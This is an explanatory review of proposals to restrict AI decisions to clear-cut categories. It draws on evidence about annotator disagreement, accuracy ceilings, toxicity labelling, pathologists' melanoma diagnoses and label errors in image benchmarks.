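# Limiting AI decisions to clear-cut categories: the evidence and the policies

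## The proposed rule and what makes a category clear

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. A car's camera system sorts shapes on the road into vehicles and pedestrians, a social media company's filter sorts comments into toxic and acceptable, and a court's risk tool sorts defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. Modern classifiers are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples how to sort, and companies and governments use many of them to make or shape decisions about people. One proposal for governing them would let AI decide only where the classes are physically or formally well separated, as cats are from cars, and would keep it out of disputed social categories such as toxicity, emotion, or who deserves a benefit.

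The permitted categories are usually called "crisp". A category is crisp, or clear, when informed judges who have all the facts almost always agree on what belongs to it. It is contested when people agree on the facts but dispute its boundary, meaning or legitimacy. The rule rests on the intuition that a program which learns from people's verdicts needs those verdicts to agree. Santa Clara University's *To deploy AI wisely we need to understand its limitations* makes a similar point about choosing a spouse: AI works well where the objective is easy to quantify, but people have very different notions of a "better" choice of spouse, so leaving it to software might hamper them.

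### Three strengths of the rule

The strictest version is a ban, or domain restriction, which keeps AI out of a whole kind of decision. The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) proposes one for American criminal justice. It calls for a moratorium on AI in pretrial detention decisions but leaves room for lower-risk work such as speeding up intake. It argues from the danger of harm and the vulnerability of people in custody, not from the vagueness of the category, so it restricts AI as the rule would but for different reasons.

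In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues take a different approach that comes close to a ban. They argue that any system that makes decisions about people by predicting their future should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids seven flaws common in such tools. This presumption applies only to predictions, so it doesn't cover a toxicity filter, which judges a comment that already exists.

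A milder version of the rule lets AI gather evidence or suggest an answer in contested domains but forbids full automation, in which a decision takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, defends this version with the example of planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the care should be. Li wants people to lead and AI to support them in such cases, however good the models become.

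The most permissive version of the rule lets AI decide in contested domains but requires it to abstain from individual unclear cases and pass them to a person. A comment filter, for example, would remove comments that nearly everyone calls abuse and send doubtful ones to moderators. This works only if the system can tell which cases are doubtful.

In practice people blend these versions and add other considerations. *HAIF* (2026), for example, is a framework for teams that mix people and AI. It grades each task by how structured it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well AI has done on that type of task before. Clarity matters a lot in this framework but is never enough by itself. A structured, verifiable task where AI has a mature record gets the highest of four tiers of autonomy if errors would be minor, but only the second tier if they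 would be serious. A task with little structure stays in the lowest tier whatever the AI's record, and the framework restricts AI's use there when the stakes are high.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice of dividing decisions between machines and people is older than machine learning. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, asked which business decisions computers could take over. They used the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of a decision: finding the problem, working out possible solutions, and choosing one. If someone can write rules for all three phases, the decision is structured, and a computer can do most or all of it. In their standard example, a computer reorders stock when inventory falls below a set point, using a formula for the quantity. If only some phases have rules, the decision is semi-structured, and a person and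 a computer divide the phases between them. Lawyers use a related test based on whether an official has discretion, meaning the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes.

Gorry and Scott Morton expected decisions to keep moving across their line. Reordering stock had once been skilled work for a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. Such movement is a problem for a fixed list of forbidden domains. But reordering crossed the line because everybody already knew what a good order was and lacked only the method, so the example is weak evidence about decisions where people dispute the goal.

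The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave the idea its best-known modern form in a 2019 talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*. He sorted AI applications into three groups, each with its own limit on accuracy. The first is perception, which includes face recognition, speech to text and diagnosis from scans. Progress was fast because these tasks have a ground truth, such as whether two photographs show the same person. The second is automating judgement, which includes detecting spam and hate speech and grading essays. He said AI "will never be perfect" at these tasks because reasonable people can disagree about the correct decision. The third is predicting social outcomes, such as reoffending or job performance, which he called "fundamentally dubious" because nobody can know the future.

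Narayanan did not ask for a ban on the judgement group. He observed that society seemed to have adopted those systems already and needed to govern them, for instance with due process for people whose posts a platform wrongly removes. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, a post about the book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, explains that AI can learn where a line runs once moderators have labelled thousands of examples on either side, but that drawing the line is harder because it takes a judgement about values. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, reports Narayanan's view that his criticism is still aimed at high-stakes predictions about people and largely does not extend to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

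Philosophers have long argued about what a blurred boundary is, such as the point at which a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applied that argument to system design. Epistemicists hold that an exact number of grains marks the boundary, but we don't know it. Designers who think this way about human values try to learn them from more data on people's preferences. Ontic incomparabilists hold that nothing in the world favours one cut-off over another, and people who think this way about values tend to reject the system altogether. Semantic indeterminists hold that a community's usage sets the boundary, so Persians and Romans could use different cut-offs without disagreeing about the sand itself. Designers who take this view of values tend to use tools that check whether outcomes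 are equitable across groups.

Dobbe and colleagues contend that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness, and that the people a system affects have to deliberate about it. Their analysis helps explain why the argument over toxicity filters keeps repeating. A company that surveys its users to find the "true" threshold is acting as an epistemicist, assuming that such a threshold exists, while the campaigner who wants the filter gone thinks there is none. Dobbe and colleagues call it an open question whether refusal on its own can lead to a more just society, so they do not fully side with the campaigner.

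Li draws nearly the same line, using a distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. AI can help when a decision is hard because information is missing, but more data does not help when the parties read the same information in conflicting ways. This test is better than a list of domains, because writers can classify the same domain differently. Li's first example of a task with clear ground truth is spam filtering, which Narayanan had put in the group where reasonable people disagree. Later in the paper, Li uses spam on a hobbyist forum to illustrate a task that resists automation, because spammers adapt to every filter.

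### Four properties inside one word

People who call a category crisp may have any of four properties in mind.

One thing that makes a category clear is agreement on its definition. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes disputes over how to measure a concept from disputes over what it means. Researchers can share an understanding of socioeconomic status and still argue over whether income captures it. But people who mean different things by fairness disagree about values, and better measurement won't resolve that. Much apparent disagreement is more superficial than either kind. In an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a reader could mark "Berlin" in a sentence opening "Berlin decided" as a place or as an organisation, and one line of instructions would settle which to use.

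Observability is how far the evidence the system receives determines which class a case belongs to. The same paper's example is a comment containing a reclaimed slur, a word that the group it once insulted now uses for itself. Whether the comment is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal, so even people who agree completely on what hate speech is might be unable to classify it.

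A category is well separated when few cases fall near its boundary. Cats and cars are well separated because hardly anything lies between them. The category "taller than 180 centimetres" has many borderline cases because many adults are within a centimetre of that height, even though nobody disputes what a centimetre is.

Another consideration is acceptance, meaning whether people think anyone should use the category for the decision at all. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) isolates acceptance with a thought experiment about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. In the thought experiment, they find no disparity, but detaining people for crimes they have yet to commit is still a form of "precrime", and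 its legitimacy is still disputed.

An experiment shows that improving one of these properties need not improve another. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) had people rate the toxicity of online comments with a tool that recorded each rater's own uncertainty separately from the disagreement between raters. Adding context reduced raters' own uncertainty by 25.7% in the tenth of comments where it had been greatest, but when context was added to every comment, disagreement between raters rose by 3.54%. Guidelines produced by group deliberation reduced disagreement by 11.2% in the tenth of comments where raters had been furthest apart. In a companion task, rating how similar two words are, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2%, about twice as much. This difference would be expected if toxicity is the more contested notion, though two tasks are weak evidence for that.

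### Five cases against the four properties

The table gives rough verdicts on five familiar cases.

| Case | Agreement on the definition | Observability | Separation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or car in a photograph | Yes | High | High | Yes |
| Being over 18, judged from a face | Yes | Low near 18 | Low | Mostly, for age limits |
| Toxic comment | No | Partial | Low | Disputed |
| Emotion from a face | Partial | Low | Low | Disputed |
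| Future reoffending | Yes, once a recorded arrest defines it | Low | High | Disputed |

The cat and the car pass everything, which is why they make such a comfortable example and such a poor guide to the rest.

Being over 18 is an exact category, because the law defines it to the day and a birth certificate can prove it. Ages have no gap around 18, though, so a system that checks ages at the door of a student bar will see many people close to the line. This causes no difficulty if the system can check their documents, but it makes judging from photographs hard, because a face does not show a date of birth. Having many cases near the boundary is therefore a problem only to the extent that the evidence is inexact.

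Toxicity does poorly on nearly all the criteria for a clear category. Missing context explains part of the disagreement over what is toxic, but *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites work by Sandri and colleagues that points to subjectivity as the dominant cause. They sorted disagreements over offensive language into those caused by sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

Whether a face is smiling is close to a physical fact, but what the person feels is a separate question, since people can smile without being happy. Emotion categories can also be hard to tell apart. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), a study of three emotion datasets, found that the categories overlap, and that disputes over whether an emotion is present are separable from disputes over how strong it is. Two people who both see anger but rate its strength differently disagree about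 a boundary, whereas if one sees anger and the other fear, the problem is in the definition or the evidence.

Reoffending is the strongest counterexample to the rule as usually worded. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This is a formal category with almost perfect separation, since a person either was arrested in that period or was not. But arrest is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for reoffending, and Narayanan notes in his talk that a tool trained on arrests partly predicts police habits. Nor does the evidence available beforehand reliably predict the outcome. He cites a 2018 comparison in which COMPAS, with 137 pieces of information per defendant, was right 65% of the time, while a simple formula using only age and number of prior offences was right 67%.

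A rule that admits "formally well separated" classes would therefore admit reoffending as a category. Anyone can also make a contested category formally exact by choosing a proxy for it. Wang and colleagues list a health programme that uses cost as a proxy for medical need, and a child welfare tool that uses foster care placement or repeated referrals as a proxy for maltreatment. These proxies can be counted, but using them hides the dispute over the category without resolving it.

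The four properties also call for different remedies. Abstention seems well suited to the young customer at the bar, because staff can ask for the missing document. It can help somewhat with toxicity, where people agree about some comments. It does not address an objection to predictive detention itself, which applies to confident predictions as much as to doubtful ones.

### How researchers measure agreement

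Most evidence on whether a category is clear comes from annotation. Researchers give annotators, who may be people or AI models standing in for them, a set of items, such as comments or photographs, and a codebook of written definitions and rules. The annotators assign each item a class, called a label, which is later used to train or test a classifier. The researchers then compare the labels that different annotators gave to the same item.

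The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, and it misleads when one class is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

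Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as toxic or not and agree on 92. Toxic comments are rare, so both say yes to 2 and no to 90, and the 8 disagreements split evenly. Each annotator therefore says yes 6 times and no 94 times. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on yes 0.36% of the time and on no 88.36% of the time, or 88.72% in total. Kappa, which adjusts for this chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. Now suppose toxic comments are common, and the annotators agree on 46 yes and 46 no, with the same 8 disagreements. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.84. Raw agreement is 92% in both cases, but the lower kappa reflects real disagreement about which comments are toxic. In the rare case, the annotators agreed on only two of the ten comments that at least one of them called toxic.

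Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it gives nearly the same values in this example. Researchers prefer it when they have more than two annotators or missing data, or when the labels form a scale on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

Readers cannot tell from any of these numbers which property has failed. Cloud cover is physical and does not involve contested values, yet *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports a median kappa of only 0.31 between volunteers who sorted camera frames by cloud cover under written rules. Of the votes on frames that the reference annotator had marked "cloudy", 59% went to the neighbouring class "obscured" and only 21% to "cloudy". Pairs of volunteers chose the same class 47% of the time and came within one class of each other 79% of the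 time. The classes are poorly separated, but someone who read only the kappa might think cloud cover was a contested category.

High agreement can mislead too. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation. They stress that annotators can agree because they share the same mistake. Design choices can also raise agreement but lose meaning. One interviewee's team, which was coding trial transcripts for sexual stereotyping of women, enlarged the unit of text to raise agreement. A remark that lawyers repeated five times might then count only once, although the repetition was part of its effect on listeners. Harvey and colleagues also point to 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and to the lack of consensus on what counts as a good score.

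They sort the causes of bad labels into five: annotators' errors, ambiguous instructions, data that cannot settle the answer, subjectivity, and annotators who are the wrong people to ask. Asking the same annotator the same question again some weeks later helps to separate carelessness from conviction, because careless answers tend to change more. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Stable, opposing convictions also impose an accuracy ceiling, the best score any classifier could reach when judged against individual people who disagree.

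## How much annotators disagree, and the limit that sets

Suppose 60 people in 100 call a comment toxic and 40 call it acceptable. If a filter removes the comment, 60% of them will agree with the decision, and if it leaves the comment up, 40% will. The filter therefore does best by following the majority, and the most agreement it can get on that comment is the majority's share. More training data won't raise that limit, because the filter gives everyone the same answer and people disagree about what the answer should be.

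### The accuracy ceiling

The average of these best scores over all items is the accuracy ceiling. If $p_i(y)$ is the share of annotators who would give item $i$ the label $y$, and there are $M$ items, then

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_y\, p_i(y)$$

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) expresses the same result in terms of error, as the lowest that any classifier can achieve against a randomly drawn annotator.

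Suppose that for 80% of comments, 98% of annotators agree on the label, and for the other 20%, only 60% agree. A system can then match individual annotators' labels at most 90.4% of the time (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.904). The contested 20% of comments account for 8 of the 9.6 percentage points lost to disagreement. A system that abstained on those comments could match up to 98% of the labels on the rest, and the most permissive version of the rule is based on this calculation.

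The rate at which annotators agree with each other is lower than the ceiling, though people often confuse the two. In this example, two randomly drawn people agree on about 96% of the clear comments and 52% of the contested ones, or 87.3% overall. A classifier at the ceiling would match people more often than they match each other, and to do so it only has to give the most common answer for each comment.

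The ceiling also depends on the standard the classifier is tested against. If the standard is the majority label instead of individual annotators' labels, a classifier that predicts the majority label for each item scores 100%, so there is no ceiling. There is also no ceiling if the standard is a ruling by a recognised authority, such as a court or a platform's policy team, provided the authority rules consistently.

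Scoring against the majority treats dissenters as people who got the answer wrong, whether they number 2 in 100 or 40 in 100. That is often reasonable for photographs of cats, where an occasional dissenter probably wasn't paying attention. Scoring against an authority assumes that somebody is entitled to settle the matter, as an umpire is in a cricket match. Neither choice changes how many people will object to the decision. A filter that matches the majority label every time still removes a comment that 60 people in 100 would remove and 40 would keep.

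A majority label from a small panel is also less reliable than it seems. If annotators overall are split 60 to 40, a majority of three chosen at random will give the minority's answer 35% of the time. If the labels in the example came from panels of three, the ceiling against those labels would be 92.9%, only a little higher than against individuals.

Small panels of annotators make it hard to measure the limit that disagreement sets. When three people vote yes or no, at least two must agree, so the majority is always at least two thirds. If opinion on an item is evenly divided, the winning side gets 75% of the panel's vote on average, though its real share is 50%. Careless answers have the opposite effect, making people look more divided than they are.

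Inoshita shows how much this matters using GoEmotions, a dataset of texts that annotators labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, with only about 3.4 annotators per text. When he grouped the emotions into seven broad classes, his estimates of the unavoidable error ran from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, and fell to 20% when he used the most cautious method and removed the estimated effect of annotator carelessness. A widely used classifier was wrong 39% of the time. One method implied that none of this error could be avoided, while another implied that most of it could. The only conclusion that held under every method was that at least about a third of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

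His estimates of unavoidable error for single emotions range from 0.3% for grief to 21.8% for neutral. The low figure for grief is weak evidence that grief is easy to classify. Annotators chose it only about 0.3% of the time, so a classifier that never reported it would be wrong about that often.

### Separating slips from opinions

The best-known attempt to measure this limit is *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues. They wanted to know why toxicity classifiers with near-perfect test scores kept annoying users, and they suspected that the scores didn't reflect real disagreement among annotators. To measure that disagreement, they had to separate stable opinions from slips such as misreadings and passing moods. They count an answer as a slip if it differs from the person's primary label, which is the one that person would give most often if asked about the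 same item many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers.

Repeated questions reveal how common slips are. If someone departs from their primary label with probability $p$, their two answers to the same yes-or-no question differ when exactly one of them is a slip. This happens with probability $r = 2p(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a public dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. In about 100,000 cases, annotators had unknowingly or deliberately relabelled a comment they had already labelled. Few comments had enough repeats to analyse alone, so the researchers pooled comments on which annotators were similarly divided.

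Gordon and colleagues give the example of a comment that 6 of 10 annotators called toxic. On comments like it, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%. They estimate that 54% of the labels on such a comment are settled votes for toxic, 28% are settled votes for acceptable, and 18% are slips. Removing the slips changes the split from 60-40 to about 65-35, so about a third of people still firmly disagree with the majority.

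Some datasets had no repeated labels. For those, the researchers predicted each person's answers from the answers of people with similar records, as a film recommendation service does, and counted any answer that differed from the prediction as a slip. This method can give the classifier a higher score than repeated labels would, because it can count an unusual but settled opinion as a slip.

They then took a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority label and scored it against individual annotators' labels. On an ordinary test, this model would score 100% on everything.

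| Task | Measure | Score with slips removed | Score with all labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | ROC AUC | 0.734 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity of comments | Precision | 0.774 | 0.710 |
| Toxicity of comments | Recall | 0.494 | 0.413 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 62.6% | 49.1% |
| Adult content of web pages | Accuracy | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Which sense of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | 99.7% | 98.7% |
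| Object in a photograph (CIFAR-10H) | Accuracy | 91.1% | 90.1% |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of examples flagged as toxic that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic examples that the model flags. Here each example is one person's verdict on a comment. When the perfect model flags a comment, about 77% of people agree on average. Its recall means that about half of people's "toxic" verdicts were for comments that most annotators found acceptable.

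Only the accuracy score is strictly the highest that any classifier could reach, although Gordon and colleagues describe all these scores that way. A filter that flagged every comment would have a recall of 1, and an ordinary toxicity model they tested had a recall of 0.499, slightly above the "perfect" model's. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, but the perfect model gives only a yes or a no. A model that gave the share of people who would object could rank comments better and score above 0.734. That figure is a limit on following the majority with a yes-or-no decision, and it is less relevant to a system that sorts comments into a queue for moderators.

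The toxicity scores also can't be compared directly with the other rows, because the measures differ. The credibility figure is the weakest. It comes from 26 freelance workers' opinions of 50 articles, and the estimated slip rate was 30%, far higher than for any other task.

The comparison between adult content and photographs is sounder because both have accuracy scores. Adult content scores 79.5% and photographs 91.1%, a modest gap of 11.6 points. Those figures come from different ways of estimating slips, and using the same method for both shrinks the gap to 7.6 points. Photographs are also 8.6 points below word senses. These results look more like a gradient than two separate kinds of task.

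Gordon and colleagues partly checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. Their correction moved the accuracy score 27% of the way towards the score computed from those annotators' usual answers, so it improves on raw labels but is far from removing every slip.

Even so, the main result is hard to dismiss. The ordinary toxicity model had a ROC AUC of 0.973 on the usual test, which would have beaten every entry in a public competition. Its ROC AUC was 0.726 when measured against individual people's judgments. A company could truthfully report the first number and still get constant complaints.

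A stricter definition may not resolve much of the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, and another in which moderators of the same Reddit forum disagreed with each other about 29% of removed posts. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) warns that people given more precise definitions may suppress their real views to supply the "right" answer. Agreement then rises because the annotators are reporting what the codebook says. Their labels would mislead a platform that wants to know what its users find toxic, though they're fine for one that only wants to enforce its own rules.

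### Who disagrees, and about what

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a label as the sum of three things: a meaning that annotators share, one person's consistent departure from it, and a momentary slip. A single correct answer makes sense when the consistent departures are small. Some disagreements are not departures. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on reasoning about toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements and allowed for cases where both answers were correct and cases where one disagreement followed from an earlier one.

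Consistent disagreements between annotators might depend on their identities, since members of a group may read a comment about it differently from other people. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three pools of American raters, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had picked two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups.

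On average, the pools barely differed. The odds that the third pool would call a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not detectably different from the African American pool's. But on more than 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of each identity pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These gaps went in both directions, so they cancelled out. Comments with large gaps mentioned identity groups 71% of the time, compared with about 49% for comments where the pools' averages were the same. Some gaps must be due to chance, as they would be between any two panels of five.

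The same raters differed much less over narrower questions. Gaps of a full point occurred on about 6% of comments for attacks on identity and 8.5% for insults, but on under 1% for threats and profanity. The narrower questions used a three-point scale, which explains part of the contrast with toxicity but not the differences among the narrower questions. The low figure for threats is probably due in part to how few news comments contain one, since most then give raters nothing to disagree about. Still, the result suggests that a platform might find fairly clear categories inside a contested one, and that a ban on AI decisions across the whole domain would rule those out too.

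The direction of the disagreement depends on the group. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated comments about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated comments about Asian people as less toxic. No single adjustment, such as making the filter stricter whenever a comment mentions a minority, would fix both problems.

Identity also explains only part of the disagreement. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model to predict how offensive each annotator would find a text on a five-point scale. With the text alone, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either annotators' demographics or their survey answers about their experiences and opinions of online content reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Some disagreement is therefore systematic, but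 most of the error remained.

Low agreement can occur without a split between groups. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for judgements of whether content is safe, with little sign that demographics drove the differences. Judgements of politeness had a higher alpha, 0.44, but differed strongly by race.

In *Who and What?*, the largest analysis so far, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined more than 205,000 labels from four datasets of harmful language. After allowing for some people being harsher than others and some texts being worse, they found that no demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself in the two datasets they analysed whole. Most of the reliable effects in those two datasets came from the text alone, such as how many negative words it contained. The rest came from combinations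 of factors. In one dataset, hateful words swayed older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In the other, the effect of age depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones.

Many of these patterns are unreliable. When Maurer and colleagues split a third dataset's annotators into two random halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, the best predictors were whether the annotator thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Those opinions explain little because they are close to being the toxicity judgement itself.

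The ceiling is an average, so it doesn't show who disagrees with the decisions. It is the same whether dissent is random, so that every user occasionally sees a decision they dislike, or follows groups, so that the same people repeatedly do. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives each annotator one vote and so disadvantages minorities.

Fleisig and colleagues would give more weight to the people a text targets, on the grounds that they bear the harm and know the context. This would shift authority from the majority to the targeted group, but disagreement would remain because members of that group differ too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs within the communities that use them.

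### Experts looking at tissue

The rule is based on the assumption that physical categories don't have these problems. Cancer is a good test of this because it is clearly physical and the annotators are highly trained.

In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined slides of 792 skin lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals suspected of being melanoma. They classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, a mole, or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. On 9.1%, fewer than five agreed on a diagnosis, and the most experienced pathologist decided.

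Applying the ceiling formula to their votes gives at most 87.1%. An AI system that always gave the panel's most common diagnosis would therefore disagree with a randomly chosen member at least one time in eight. For the lesions that ended up classified as non-invasive melanoma, the ceiling is 74%, lower than the figure for adult content on web pages. Correcting for slips, which these calculations don't do, would raise the ceilings somewhat. The sample also excludes the many ordinary moles that no doctor would remove.

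The panel disagreed most near the boundary. It was unanimous on 81% of invasive melanomas more than 4 millimetres thick, but on only 22% of those up to 1 millimetre thick. On a third of these thinner melanomas, no diagnosis had a majority. An older experiment on breast biopsies, *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation*, found a similar pattern. Physicians matched an expert consensus on 91% of invasive cancers and 71% of plainly benign samples, but on only 39% of samples with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and 35% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

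Extra tests and second opinions may reduce disagreement. All eight hospitals made the original diagnoses during routine care, but one hospital's pathology department routinely stained suspicious samples for extra markers and required a second pathologist to confirm any melanoma. Its diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, against 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. The hospitals may have had different patients, so this evidence is only suggestive.

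Some of the disagreement, though, is about what the category means. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, gave 13 breast pathology experts ten biopsies and asked whether each showed atypia. They chose difficult biopsies, so the kappa of 0.22 is a poor guide to agreement in everyday practice. Healthy cells of this type line up in an orderly direction, and some experts took a loss of that order as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign against. The disagreement matters because, under British guidelines, a woman with this kind of atypia has another procedure and, if it finds no cancer, yearly scans for five years, whereas a woman without atypia returns to routine screening.

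The experts then met twice to discuss the cases, and their agreement rose from 64% to 77%. The majority view reversed on two of the ten biopsies. On one of them, the experts first voted 10 to 3 in favour of atypia and later voted 6 to 3 against, with fewer experts voting. A classifier trained on the first vote would have learned a label that the panel later rejected.

Boundaries can also move over longer periods. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes how pathologists re-examined lesions diagnosed as abnormal moles 20 years earlier. Without knowing the original diagnosis, they classified about a third of the lesions as melanoma, because the profession had lowered its threshold for that diagnosis.

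These disputes differ from the ones about toxicity because pathologists broadly want a diagnosis to tell them the same thing, whether the lesion will harm the patient. Long-term outcomes could in principle show where the line should go, although once a lesion is removed, no one can see what it would have done. No follow-up study could prove to people who laughed at a joke that it was toxic. An accuracy ceiling doesn't reflect this difference, which is a reason not to use it alone to decide where AI belongs.

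### Wrong labels in image benchmarks

Even photographs of everyday objects, which should be easier to label than tissue, are sometimes mislabeled, though researchers have long treated their labels as the truth. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people review labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious in ten widely used test sets. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in these sets were wrong.

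The figure for ImageNet, the best-known collection, is much higher. Its standard test has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all of them with a team of seven trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list.

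Many of these are errors that anyone would recognize on seeing the picture, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier. Others can't be identified from the image alone. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an American snake that a non-expert could hardly tell from the viper. The team identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which no classifier could have done with only the image.

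Volkov and colleagues also had trouble with definitions. They had expected to write the guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising them because of questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. These disputes were about meaning, in a domain where hardly anyone's values are at stake, and the team could resolve them by picking a convention.

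Even so, careful relabellers can disagree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with one from 2020. The two put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and 15.7%, and they agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of photographs. Much of that agreement would arise by chance, since most labels are right, so kappa is only about 0.4, close to the eight pathologists' kappa for non-invasive melanoma. The two teams followed different procedures, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

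Wrong labels make classifiers look worse than they are. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the photographs and found 1,892 where every classifier disagreed with the label. In 61% of those with a settled verdict, the label was wrong. Only 11% were true hard cases, meaning correctly labelled photographs of a single object. So when a classifier and a label conflict over a physical object, someone can usually look again and find out which is wrong, but looking again at a contested comment may just reproduce the disagreement among annotators.

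Guo also examined CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with ten classes, such as cat, bird and automobile. About 50 people had voted on each image, and their most common answer differed from the official label on 0.8% of images. Gordon and colleagues put the ceiling for the same images at 91.1% when scoring against individual people's answers, so the choice of standard makes a difference of about 8 points even on these simple images.

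ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are both collections of photographs of physical things, but the rate of wrong labels is about 14 times as high in ImageNet. Annotators labeling CIFAR-10 have to tell a cat from a car, while those labeling ImageNet also have to tell one kind of desert snake from another. A rule that allowed AI decisions wherever the categories are physical things would treat the two tasks alike.

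## Experiments comparing classifiers on clear and contested labels

The studies of comments, tissue and photographs used different annotators and procedures, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how much harder contested categories are. A more controlled experiment has the same annotators and classifiers label many categories under similar rules. Large language models, which are AI systems that respond to written instructions, make this practical because researchers can give them the same codebook that people use.

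Experiments that compare classifiers on clear and contested labels mostly measure reliability, which is whether repeated labelling of an item gives the same answer. Validity is whether the answer captures the intended concept. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, associate random errors with unreliability and systematic errors with invalidity. For example, a program that called a speech "moral" whenever it contained the word "justice" would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would also count speeches that only mention a justice ministry.

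Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers usually validate a language model by showing that its labels correlate with people's, although people's labels may be invalid too. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, for example, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students sort sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed a feeling, judged a person or appraised a thing. The students did not agree well with each other, while language models came closer to the labels of one trained linguist. After further training, a model reached an F1 of 0.77 against her labels (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). So a model can learn one linguist's reading of these categories, but the study had no second linguist to show whether experts share it.

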